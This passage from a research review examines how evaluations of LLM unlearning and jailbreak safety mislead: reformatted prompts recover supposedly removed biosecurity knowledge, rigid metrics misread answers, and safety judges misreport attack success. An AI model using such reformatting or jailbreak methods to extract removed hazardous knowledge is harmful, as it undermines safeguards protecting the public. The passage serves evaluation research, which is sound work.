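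The original model moves in the opposite direction, losing 20.9 points between the bare prompt and the prompt with both additions. The gap between it and TAR-Bio-v1, which a reader would take as the effect of unlearning, shrinks from 47.1 points in the first column to 14.8 in the last. Some of the original model's loss probably comes from a scoring fault, since chat models often begin their replies with words other than the answer letter. The two TAR versions also change order, with version 1 looking 4.1 points better than version 2 under the bare prompt but 4.9 to 15.5 points worse under the other three.

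TAR's developers released version 2 after finding that many biology texts had got into version 1's retain set. Version 2's score stays near the guessing rate in all four rows, and Qi and colleagues found no rise with extraction either. But it also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". They measured this with perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, which is higher when the text is less predictable to that model. On 100 such questions, the average perplexity of the responses was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for version 1 and 16.4 for version 2, rising to 91.6 for version 2 with the start token added. A checkpoint that has trouble with biology in general will score near chance however the questions are formatted, so a stable low score doesn't show that the method removed only the hazardous knowledge.

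The start token also affected scores on the tests of remaining ability. Version 2 scored 24.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, without the token and 0.2% with it. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 21.1% without the token and 0.0% with it. The token raised its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 2.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The original model's scores on these three tests changed by at most 1.2 points. For their main comparison, Qi and colleagues used whichever setting gave the higher score on each test, so a harness with one fixed setting would have reported a different loss of ability from unlearning.

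The extraction prompt could have inflated the headline result. It told GPT-4o to return "E", which counted as wrong, if the response did not contain "the correct answer". GPT-4o may know many of the answers, so this wording could have led it to judge the responses instead of only extracting their answers. Human readers, who checked the responses that a simple text search couldn't settle, also got a figure above 45%, so any such effect was probably small.

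### Answering WMDP without the questions

Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR-Bio-v1 retains more hazardous knowledge than the original evaluation suggested. Comparing 45% with 25% may overstate the amount, because a model without that knowledge would not score 25%.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the four options of each WMDP biosecurity question without the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorization is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, since the model's reported training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP appeared. The options contain clues to the answer, and always choosing the longest one scores 46% without any knowledge of biology.

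All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, the expected number would be about 179, so the models seem to use the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 questions aside and called the other 868 the robust subset.

They also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtered models are the closest equivalent to retain models for WMDP. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

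| Training data | All questions | The 405 questions | Robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The unfiltered model scores 27.8 points above guessing on the full set, and strong filtering removes only 12.9 of those points. The rest presumably come from general biology knowledge, clues in the options and whatever the filter missed. We should therefore expect a model of this kind to score closer to 40% than to 25% after perfect removal.

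TAR started from a different and stronger model, so 40% isn't the right floor for it either. Still, its score with the template and extraction is about what the longest-option rule gets. The rise from 24.0% shows that the official figure didn't measure ignorance, but not how much of the recovered accuracy is hazardous knowledge. A model that had lost this knowledge but regained the ability to handle multiple-choice questions could also score in the forties. The biology texts in version 1's retain set are a separate reason to think some knowledge survived. Repeating the templated run on the robust subset would be a better test.

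O'Brien and colleagues also built a cloze version with 1,076 questions, on which the filtered models fell to chance. The format also changed how filtering compared with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking kept scores slightly lower than filtering did on the robust multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher on the cloze version.

### Moving the correct answer

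Even an accuracy at or below the guessing rate can depend on the position of the correct answer. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* with models they had unlearned on WMDP. They reported unlearning performance as 100% minus accuracy, as is common. One method, GradDiff, which lowers the probability of the forget text while keeping up that of the retain text, scored 76.0, or 24% accuracy. When the researchers moved the correct answer from position A to position D without changing its wording, GradDiff's score rose to 100.

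The unlearned model produced nearly the same gibberish for every question, with a strong bias towards option A. A model that always picks A gets a question right when A is the correct option, but gets it wrong once the tester moves the correct answer to D. Moving the answers therefore lowered the unlearned model's accuracy even though it had not forgotten anything more.

Liao and colleagues' full results contain further signs of this behavior. After unlearning on the cybersecurity material, GradDiff and two related methods have exactly the same unlearning score (75.34%) and MMLU accuracy (25.71%). This is unlikely unless the resulting models answered almost every question with the same letter. On the biosecurity questions, GradDiff's accuracy is 24.04%, and TAR-Bio-v1's was 24.0% under the bare prompt. That may be a coincidence, or TAR-Bio-v1 may have settled on the same letter as GradDiff.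 Counting the letters each model chose would show whether this happened, and would require no further runs.

Rotating the options also helps. If the harness runs every question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, a model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25%. An accuracy below 25% would need another explanation, such as a model that avoids the correct answer.

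### Four ways to ask about one fact

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, changed the task itself, not just the template or the order of the options. They made models forget facts about 200 well-known people and then asked about each fact in four formats: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question that required the model to spell out the answer character by character. The multiple-choice items test the same knowledge as the blanks, and the spelled-out items test the same knowledge as the plain questions.

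Gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget text, cut the probability Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the correct answer from 77.46% to 39.54% in the fill-in-the-blank format, a relative drop of 48.95%. In the spelled-out format, the probability fell from 42.48% to 36.27%, a relative drop of only 14.62%.

Ye and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the tokens used in the answer. Training on text about Stephen King, who was born in 1947, can make "1947" improbable after his name, but it doesn't affect the letter "A", which expresses the same fact if 1947 is the first option. Spelling out the answer has a similar effect, because the separate characters are different tokens from the whole word. Guessing explains another part of the difference for multiple choice. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gives the correct letter about 25% of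 the time, so complete forgetting would take Llama-3 from 71.48% to 25%, a relative drop of only 65%.

The ranking of methods also depends on the format. Ye and colleagues tested gradient ascent, a more restrained version of it called negative preference optimization (NPO), and two methods that teach the model to refuse. Rejection tuning trains the model on refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table gives the relative cut on the forget set in percent, followed in parentheses by that cut minus the cut on the retain set, where a good method should change nothing.

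| Method (Llama-3) | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 (34.0) | 49.0 (28.0) | 20.0 (11.7) | 14.6 (10.4) |
| NPO | 46.8 (40.5) | 53.4 (32.1) | 19.6 (12.7) | 17.3 (12.0) |
| Rejection tuning | 58.1 (10.0) | 34.0 (4.9) | 5.7 (0.4) | 19.2 (5.3) |
| DPO | 48.9 (15.9) | 27.3 (6.9) | 4.5 (3.3) | 11.6 (5.6) |

Measured by raw reductions, rejection tuning does best on plain and spelled-out questions, NPO on fill-in-the-blank questions, and gradient ascent on multiple choice. By the numbers in parentheses, the order is the same in every format: NPO, gradient ascent, DPO, rejection tuning. Rejection tuning led on plain questions because it also made the model refuse questions about people it should have remembered.

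The results are similar for the second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Ranked by raw cuts, rejection tuning comes first and gradient ascent last on multiple choice, nearly the reverse of the order on plain questions. After subtracting the retain-set cuts, DPO is third and rejection tuning last in all four formats, while gradient ascent and NPO take the top two places. In the study's most striking result, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers on Mistral's forget set by 79.5%, but it also cut the probability on the retain set by 71.6%, which Ye and colleagues read as general damage.

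The subtraction is crude because the two sets start from different probabilities, and gaps as small as 5.6 against 5.3 mean little. Still, it suggests that much of the change in ranking between formats came from unequal side effects. Even after the subtraction, the cuts for gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-3 are about three times as large on plain questions as on spelled-out ones. Ye and colleagues' own method, which redirects the model's internal representation of one person to that of another, also makes a larger cut on plain questions (71.5%) than on multiple choice (24.5%).

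Translating a question is another way to reformat it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several evaluations with translated prompts, in which unlearning in one language did not necessarily carry over to others. Liao and colleagues report something similar for single questions that they translated into Spanish. However, two of their printed examples are weaker evidence than they suggest, because the translation restored fluent writing but not the answer. One model answered a question about laboratory suppliers in nonsense syllables, and when asked a similar question in Spanish, it wrote fluent sentences about health legislation in New York. Another model responded to a Spanish question about a toxin with a made-up family of bacteria.

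### Small edits to harmless questions

Reformatting can also reveal losses that standard utility tests miss. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, edited harmless MMLU questions by replacing a randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term frequent in WMDP's forget corpus. The correct option stayed the same, so the edit should not matter to anyone who knows the answer.

On the edited questions, Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, lost 20 points of accuracy on college biology and 27 over all MMLU subjects, which left its overall accuracy near chance. Thaker and colleagues also ran the edited questions on the original Zephyr-7B, which lost 2 and 12 points. Unlearning therefore accounts for about 18 of the 20 points lost on college biology and 15 of the 27 lost overall. A model unlearned with a variant of RMU that adds training for robustness scored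 below chance in every subject tested.

The model could still answer many of these questions in their original form, so its failures on the edited versions came from a reaction to a single term unrelated to the question rather than from missing knowledge. A standard MMLU run rarely triggers this reaction and so overstates how usable the model is.

On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues joined two questions into one prompt, the first about an author from the forget set and the second about an author from the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set, which is a proper reference for unlearning, made something up about the first author and named the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals replied that it couldn't help, so it failed to answer the retained question too. In one example, ECO, which uses a classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns forgotten material, did not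 flag the prompt, and the model answered both questions correctly. Over many pairs, the preference-trained model and ECO lost much of their ROUGE score on the retained questions. Gradient ascent, which often looks like the weaker method, scored lower on separate questions, but its score hardly changed when the questions were paired.

ECO's results on WMDP depended on the harness. Its developers trained the classifier on benchmark questions, and the harness put a line before each one introducing multiple-choice questions on a named topic. The MMLU topics in the retain set generally included the word "college", while the WMDP topics did not. The classifier learned to rely on that word and separated the two sets perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance. Anyone who rewrote that part of the template would have reported that the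 method failed.

Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models are also sensitive to wording. They argue that the consequences are worse in unlearning, where a rewording can turn a successful deletion into a privacy violation. Their comparison with the original Zephyr-7B supports the claim that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to small edits to the prompt.

### Old knowledge or new information

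A higher score in a new format suggests that the unlearned model still had the knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that some evaluations put information into the model and then count it as knowledge that the unlearning method failed to remove. They mainly criticize tests that fine-tune the unlearned model or search for a string of text that raises its score.

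Researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. It must have learned something about how such questions work or what a correct option tends to look like. If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on retained authors and its score on the forgotten ones rises, some of the gain may come from the same kind of learning.

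Optimized strings may also supply the answers they seem to bring out of the model. Feng and colleagues calculate that a long string has enough capacity, in bits, to encode those answers. They recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add.

A chat template, by contrast, is the same for every question, and its author wrote it without looking at the answers. A tester who tries four formats and reports the best one adds at most 2 bits through that choice, whereas a full answer key to 1,273 four-choice questions takes 2,546 bits. The objection therefore has little force against the TAR result. However, a small bit budget limits only how many separate answers a tester can pass to the model, not how much one good hint can raise the score. For example, an instruction to pick the longest option is only a few words long, yet following it gets 46%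 on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

Feng and colleagues' other objection, that results vary by task, also fully applies to reformatting. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO on three answer tasks, using 100 questions from each WMDP subject. They measured how often a short addition to the prompt was enough to produce the correct answer. When the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, both methods lowered this rate slightly. When the letter had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both lowered it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU mostly lowered the rate, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. Testing only the first task would therefore show little difference between the methods, while testing only the third would strongly favor RMU.

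The most useful control is to give a retain model the same reformatted questions. In the three invented cases below, an unlearned model's score rises from 25% to 40% when the format changes.

| What happened | Unlearned model, old → new format | Retain model, old → new format |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten knowledge was still there | 25 → 40 | 25 → 25 |
| The new format gives clues | 25 → 40 | 25 → 40 |
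| The method had damaged the handling of the old format | 25 → 40 | 40 → 40 |

A tester can attribute the rise in the unlearned model's score to something other than the forget set only if the retain model scores the same in the new format. Comparing the two models' gains instead would be a mistake. In the last row, the unlearned model gains 15 points and the retain model gains none, even though the unlearned model has no forgotten knowledge left.

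Adding the target model gives a scale. If U, R and T are the accuracies of the unlearned, retain and target models in the same format, then

share of the knowledge still showing = (U − R) / (T − R).

With U = 40, R = 25 and T = 65, the share is 15/40, or 38%. If R is 40 instead, the share is zero. The formula becomes unstable when T and R are close. On O'Brien and colleagues' robust subset, T is 43.2% and R is 34.7%, a difference of only 8.5 points.

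The retain model must also be familiar with the question format, or a low score caused by the format will be mistaken for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training their filtered and unfiltered models on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents, from which they had again removed the relevant biology. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset, but the filtered model still scored well below the unfiltered one, so its lower score was not due to a lack of practice with such questions.

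This control is easy to run for TOFU. For WMDP it usually isn't possible, so testers have to combine weaker checks. Running the original model in the new format shows whether the format is easier for models in general, and asking harmless questions in that format shows whether the unlearning method has damaged more than its target. Giving the model only the answer options, without the question, shows how much it can score from clues in the options. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every format side by side, in what they call a cross-format leakage matrix. Adding a row for the retain model, or for the nearest available substitute, would help readers tell whether a high score comes from knowledge left in the model or from hints in the format.

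## Tests of scoring methods against known answers

The experiments with reformatted questions changed the model's input and mostly did not test whether the scoring was correct. Testing a scoring method requires cases where the right result is known. Researchers can get these cases by controlling which facts a model is trained on, or by having people grade the answers.

### Sixty models with known training data

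Dorna and colleagues compared 12 unlearning metrics by training 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Thirty learned the facts about the 20 authors in TOFU's 10% forget set, and the other 30 never saw those facts. A metric that measures knowledge should give the first 30 higher scores, however else the models differ.

The team varied the training text to keep the test from being too easy. Ten of the informed models trained on TOFU's original question-answer pairs, ten on paraphrased answers, and ten on biographies containing the same facts. Ten of the uninformed models trained only on the retain set, ten also trained on the forget questions with wrong answers, and ten also trained on biographies of random celebrities. Each group of ten combined five learning rates with two stopping points, after five and ten passes through the data.

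Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it separates the pool of informed models from the pool of uninformed ones. They measure this by the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen informed model outscores a randomly chosen uninformed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 30 models in each pool, there are 900 pairs. The truth ratio, with a faithfulness of 0.95, puts about 45 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 72 for extraction strength (0.92) and 189 for ROUGE (0.79). A likely reason for ROUGE's weak result is that the models trained on wrong answers had learned TOFU's usual sentence patterns, which raise ROUGE scores.

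Extraction strength and a related metric, exact memorization, both compare the model's predictions with the exact words of the reference answer:

exact memorization = (tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before them) / (tokens in the answer),

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens the model needs as a start before it completes the rest exactly) / (tokens in the answer).

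Suppose the reference answer is "She writes in English", each word counts as one token, and an unlearned model now predicts "French" as the last word. Exact memorization is still 3/4, because the model gets the three unimportant words right. Extraction strength is 0, because the model doesn't produce the correct ending from any of the words before it. This advantage of extraction strength depends on where the fact appears in the answer. If the reference were "English is the language she writes in", a model might need only the first word to complete the other six. Its extraction strength would then be 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, even though the tester had to supply "English", the only word that mattered.

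A metric can separate the two pools and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. Dorna and colleagues therefore took about 400 models made with eight unlearning methods and tried to bring the knowledge back. In the relearning test, they trained each unlearned model, and a retain model, on the forget set for one pass. The score is

R = min(1, rise in the retain model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score).

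If the retain model rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the unlearned model from 0.1 to 0.5, R is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast as a model that had never been trained on them, which suggests it still had some of the knowledge when it scored 0.1. Both models train on the same text, so this design largely avoids the objection that relearning tests supply the answers.

The other test reduces the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory called quantization. This adds no information about the authors, so the score on the forget set shouldn't rise. The formula penalizes a metric when it does:

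Q = min(1, score before quantization / score after).

A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 gives Q = 0.8. The metric's robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The table shows eight of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
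| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability, paraphrased | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K (a privacy test) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength ranks first because it holds up best overall in the two recovery tests, though the truth ratio is slightly better at separating the pools. Min-K, a privacy test of the kind MUSE uses, separates the pools well but changes a lot under quantization. The effect of paraphrasing depends on the metric: it raises the faithfulness of ROUGE by 0.10 but lowers that of plain probability by 0.11. Paraphrased probability has the best relearning score but the worst faithfulness. Dorna and colleagues combine faithfulness and robustness into one score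 because a metric that hardly responds to anything will look robust.

The faithfulness scores are reported without error bars. With 30 models in each pool, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the truth ratio, 0.04 for extraction strength and 0.06 for ROUGE. The truth ratio's lead over extraction strength could easily be due to chance, but ROUGE's lower score probably isn't. The real uncertainty is larger than these estimates because many of the models are near-duplicates that differ only in learning rate or stopping point.

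The robustness figures also come from a different set of models for each metric, because Dorna and colleagues dropped models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and then those that did not qualify as unlearned under the metric being tested. All the results concern one model with a billion parameters and one benchmark. None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had gone through unlearning, so that test shows how well a metric detects ordinary knowledge. Still, these results are a much better reason to choose a metric than habit, and they count against ROUGE.

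### Word overlap against meaning

None of the 12 metrics uses a judge model. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 360 answers from unlearned models. The questions had short factual answers, such as the name of the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. The judge marked each response as correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference answer. Six people also evaluated all 360 responses. The judge's marks agreed closely with theirs, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly with them at every threshold.

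All six people agreed on 96.7% of the answers, but each saw the judge's verdict and said whether it was right, which makes agreement more likely than blind marking would. The answers were also mostly dates, names and places, so the study is weaker evidence of how a judge would handle TOFU's long sentences.

ROUGE-L gives credit for unimportant words, and it also penalizes changes in word order. In Singh and colleagues' example, the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", and the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" gets a recall of only 0.17. That score appears to come from software that treats "Of" and "of", or "France" with and without a comma, as different words. If the software ignored case and punctuation, the recall would be 0.5.

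The choice of scorer also affected the ranking of methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget famous people they learned about in pretraining. Singh and colleagues removed ten people from Phi-3 Mini with six methods, including their own, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea". When they switched from ROUGE to the judge, they also replaced the single question with a worst-case test, which counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the results for plain questions, with ranks in parentheses. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

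| Method | ROUGE-L | Judge, original question | Judge, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 (1) | 0.0 | 22.1 (2) |
| JensUn | 1.8 (2) | – | 6.1 (1) |
| DPO | 19.6 (3) | 28.2 | 42.0 (3) |
| NPO | 22.3 (4) | 24.4 | 50.4 (4) |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 (5) | 40.5 | 68.7 (5) |
| Rejection tuning | 46.3 (6) | – | 74.8 (6) |

GradDiff and JensUn swap first and second place, and the other four methods keep their ranks. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, the only change is that NPO, which had tied with DPO for third at 22.5, falls to fourth. The changes are small, and the middle column shows that the judge doesn't account for all of the movement. GradDiff's score went down slightly with the judge and rose only when the wording of the questions varied. JensUn has no score in the middle column, so it isn't clear which change put it ahead of GradDiff.

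ROUGE-L puts DPO ahead of NPO by 2.7 points, while the judge alone puts NPO ahead by 3.8 points on the same questions. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 131 questions, so NPO's lead is only five answers, and DPO leads again in the worst case. There is strong evidence that ROUGE-L scores individual answers incorrectly, but only weak evidence, at least on RWKU, that replacing it would change the ranking of well-separated methods.

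Individual answers matter when the purpose of unlearning is privacy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B with NPO and asked what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in. The original model had given the full training sentence, which says that she writes in English to reach a global audience. The unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Its ROUGE-L had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06. Both drops suggest successful forgetting, even though the model's answer was still correct.

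The paper's explanation is that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. When training makes one sentence less probable, others become more probable, and the likeliest to do so are often close paraphrases. This is a reason to expect the error to recur. NPO trains the model to make the exact reference sentence improbable, so a metric based on that sentence measures little more than whether the training worked. But a single example can't show how common such leaks are. The error can also go the other way, as in the example from Rezaei and colleagues, where ROUGE-L made a forgotten fact look remembered.

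### Prompt sensitivity that came from the scoring

If rigid scoring misreads individual answers, it might also exaggerate the effect of changing the prompt, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for ordinary models in *Flaw or Artifact?* They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the answers both with the usual automatic method (either log-likelihood scoring or a fixed extraction rule) and with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the reference answer.

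On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. Hua and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. The table gives the average correlations for the same four open models on three multiple-choice tests.

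| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A possible reason is that several templates called for a reply in a sentence, such as "The answer is [choice]", and some numbered the options instead of lettering them. If the harness then compares the probabilities of bare answer labels, it scores a form of reply that the prompt didn't call for. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the extraction rule recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and the average correlation was already 0.96 without a judge. A careful rule can therefore do as well as a judge when the answers have a regular form.

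Hua and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with those of people. Three students each marked 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Their majority verdict matched the judge's almost perfectly on the multiple-choice tests and less well on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

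So a good part of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies probably came from the scoring. But by the students' marks, whether the model was right still depended on the template for 27% of the questions. An average accuracy figure can hide this because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. This matters for unlearning, where a private fact has leaked if even one template brings it out.

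Hua and colleagues did not test unlearned models, but their finding is consistent with part of the TAR result, in which reading the full response gave a higher accuracy than comparing letters. Rigid scoring can't explain GradDiff's rise on RWKU from 0.0 to 22.1, because the same judge marked both sets of answers. A judge also marked all the answers to Singh and colleagues' own questions, where the worst case raised the original model's accuracy by 31 points and one unlearned model's by 43. Using a judge removes one source of error from an unlearning evaluation, but the tester still has to vary the questions.

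### Judging safety without a reference answer

A judge can check factual answers against a reference, but safety tests seldom provide one. In a typical test, an attacker uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) traces errors through the whole evaluation process, starting with the prompts. Common jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, without accounting for scoring errors.

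Small technical choices then affect the responses. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several plausible settings. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and fell to 47% without one. They used 100 prompts, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the effect of the system prompt is too large to be noise. On Llama-2, failing to account for one invisible whitespace token reduced the success rate from 91% to 63%. They also criticize always taking the model's most probable next token, since deployed chatbots usually sample and may produce a harmful answer that this method never produces.

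A comparison of two widely used judges covered 5.27 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. HarmBench's classifier reported higher attack success rates than StrongREJECT's, which defines success more strictly. The gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge can change rankings. At least one judge must therefore score some models more leniently than others, but the comparison had no human labels to show which judge does.

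Human ratings are available for OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Reading the values off a chart, Beyer and colleagues estimate that an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, and that difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underrated the safety of both models, o1's by 4.5 points and Claude's by 11.1.

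A short formula shows how this happens. If p is the true share of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s · p + f · (1 − p).

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending audio models, reports enough data to estimate s and f. People labeled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them. The judge had missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so s is 98.4% and f is 13.7%. With these values, a model that never produced a harmful response would appear to have an attack success rate of about 14%. If s and f are the same for two models, the judge still ranks them correctly and the measured gap between them is a little smaller than the true one, but if f differs, the ranking can change.

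The rate at which a judge flags safe responses, f, does differ between systems. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested whether giving an agent a memory of past tasks makes it less safe, and a person checked the judge on 855 pairs of responses. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5%) without memory and 112 of 678 (16.5%) with it. By the human marks, unsafe responses rose from 9.7% without memory to 20.7% with it, an increase of 11 points. By the judge's marks, they rose from 13.3% to 33.6%, an increase of 20 points, which is almost double.

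False alarms also accumulate when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that samples many variations of a prompt, went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is crude, because an attack with several flagged responses to one request succeeds if any of them is harmful, but it still shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge's errors.

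Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites published results for one jailbreak. A rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes from experiments with small models that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

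Two other studies found much better agreement. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five large commercial and open models matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that two judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, though on only 80 examples. In contrast, the three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) all agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, less than the 25% expected from three coin flips. Two of those judges were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which probably explains part of the difference.

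*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge with high overall agreement can also still flag many safe responses. The *SARSteer* judge agreed with people on 90.8% of responses, close to the figure in *Omni-SafetyBench*, but flagged one safe response in seven.

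### The settings a judge adds

A judge replaces a fixed extraction rule with another language model, which has its own prompt, version and failure modes. The choice of prompt and version seems to matter little for factual answers that can be checked against a reference. Singh and colleagues tried two other judging prompts and a newer Gemini model, and none of the worst-case scores they checked changed by more than one point. However, both judge models were from the Gemini family and might make the same mistakes.

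A judge's instructions can matter more when an answer is ambiguous, as unlearned models' answers often are. Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations and consider only the final choice. Singh and colleagues' judge counts an answer as correct if the model refuses but still reveals the key name. Suppose a model writes that it can't discuss the Salem trials, mentions Bridget Bishop (the correct answer), and finishes with "No idea". The first judge would probably mark this "forgotten" and the second "remembered". The second judge's rule is better for a privacy test.

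Comparing safety judges also requires deciding which model each one uses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluation methods, five of which rely on a general-purpose judge. It uses the same underlying model for those five so that differences between models aren't mistaken for differences between methods.

The comparison uses an uncensored judge, which is a model that has had no safety training or has had it undone, because an ordinary judge may refuse to process harmful text and so add its own errors. The comparison also counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes. Counting them as failures would lower the true success rate even though the responses were the same.

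Judge models sometimes fail to return a usable answer. In Singh and colleagues' RWKU runs, a little over 1% of the judge calls failed or produced something other than yes or no, and the team removed the affected questions for every method. Counting those questions as forgotten instead would have made unlearning look slightly better. Papers also need to record the judge's version. Singh and colleagues used a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and once a provider withdraws such a model, nobody can repeat the marking exactly. Publishing the tested models' responses would at least let others mark them again with a different judge.

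Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. Checking 100 responses is enough to expose a badly biased judge, but it gives only a rough estimate of the judge's error rate. If the judge wrongly flags 14 of 100 safe responses, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. That range is too wide to show which of two methods is better when their scores differ by only a few points.

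## Repeated runs: random seeds, sampling and numerical precision

A check of 100 responses leaves a wide margin of error, and so can a single run of a whole evaluation. Two runs of the same harness on the same checkpoint may give different scores even if the researcher changed nothing on purpose. Write the score from one run as

score = μ + ε,

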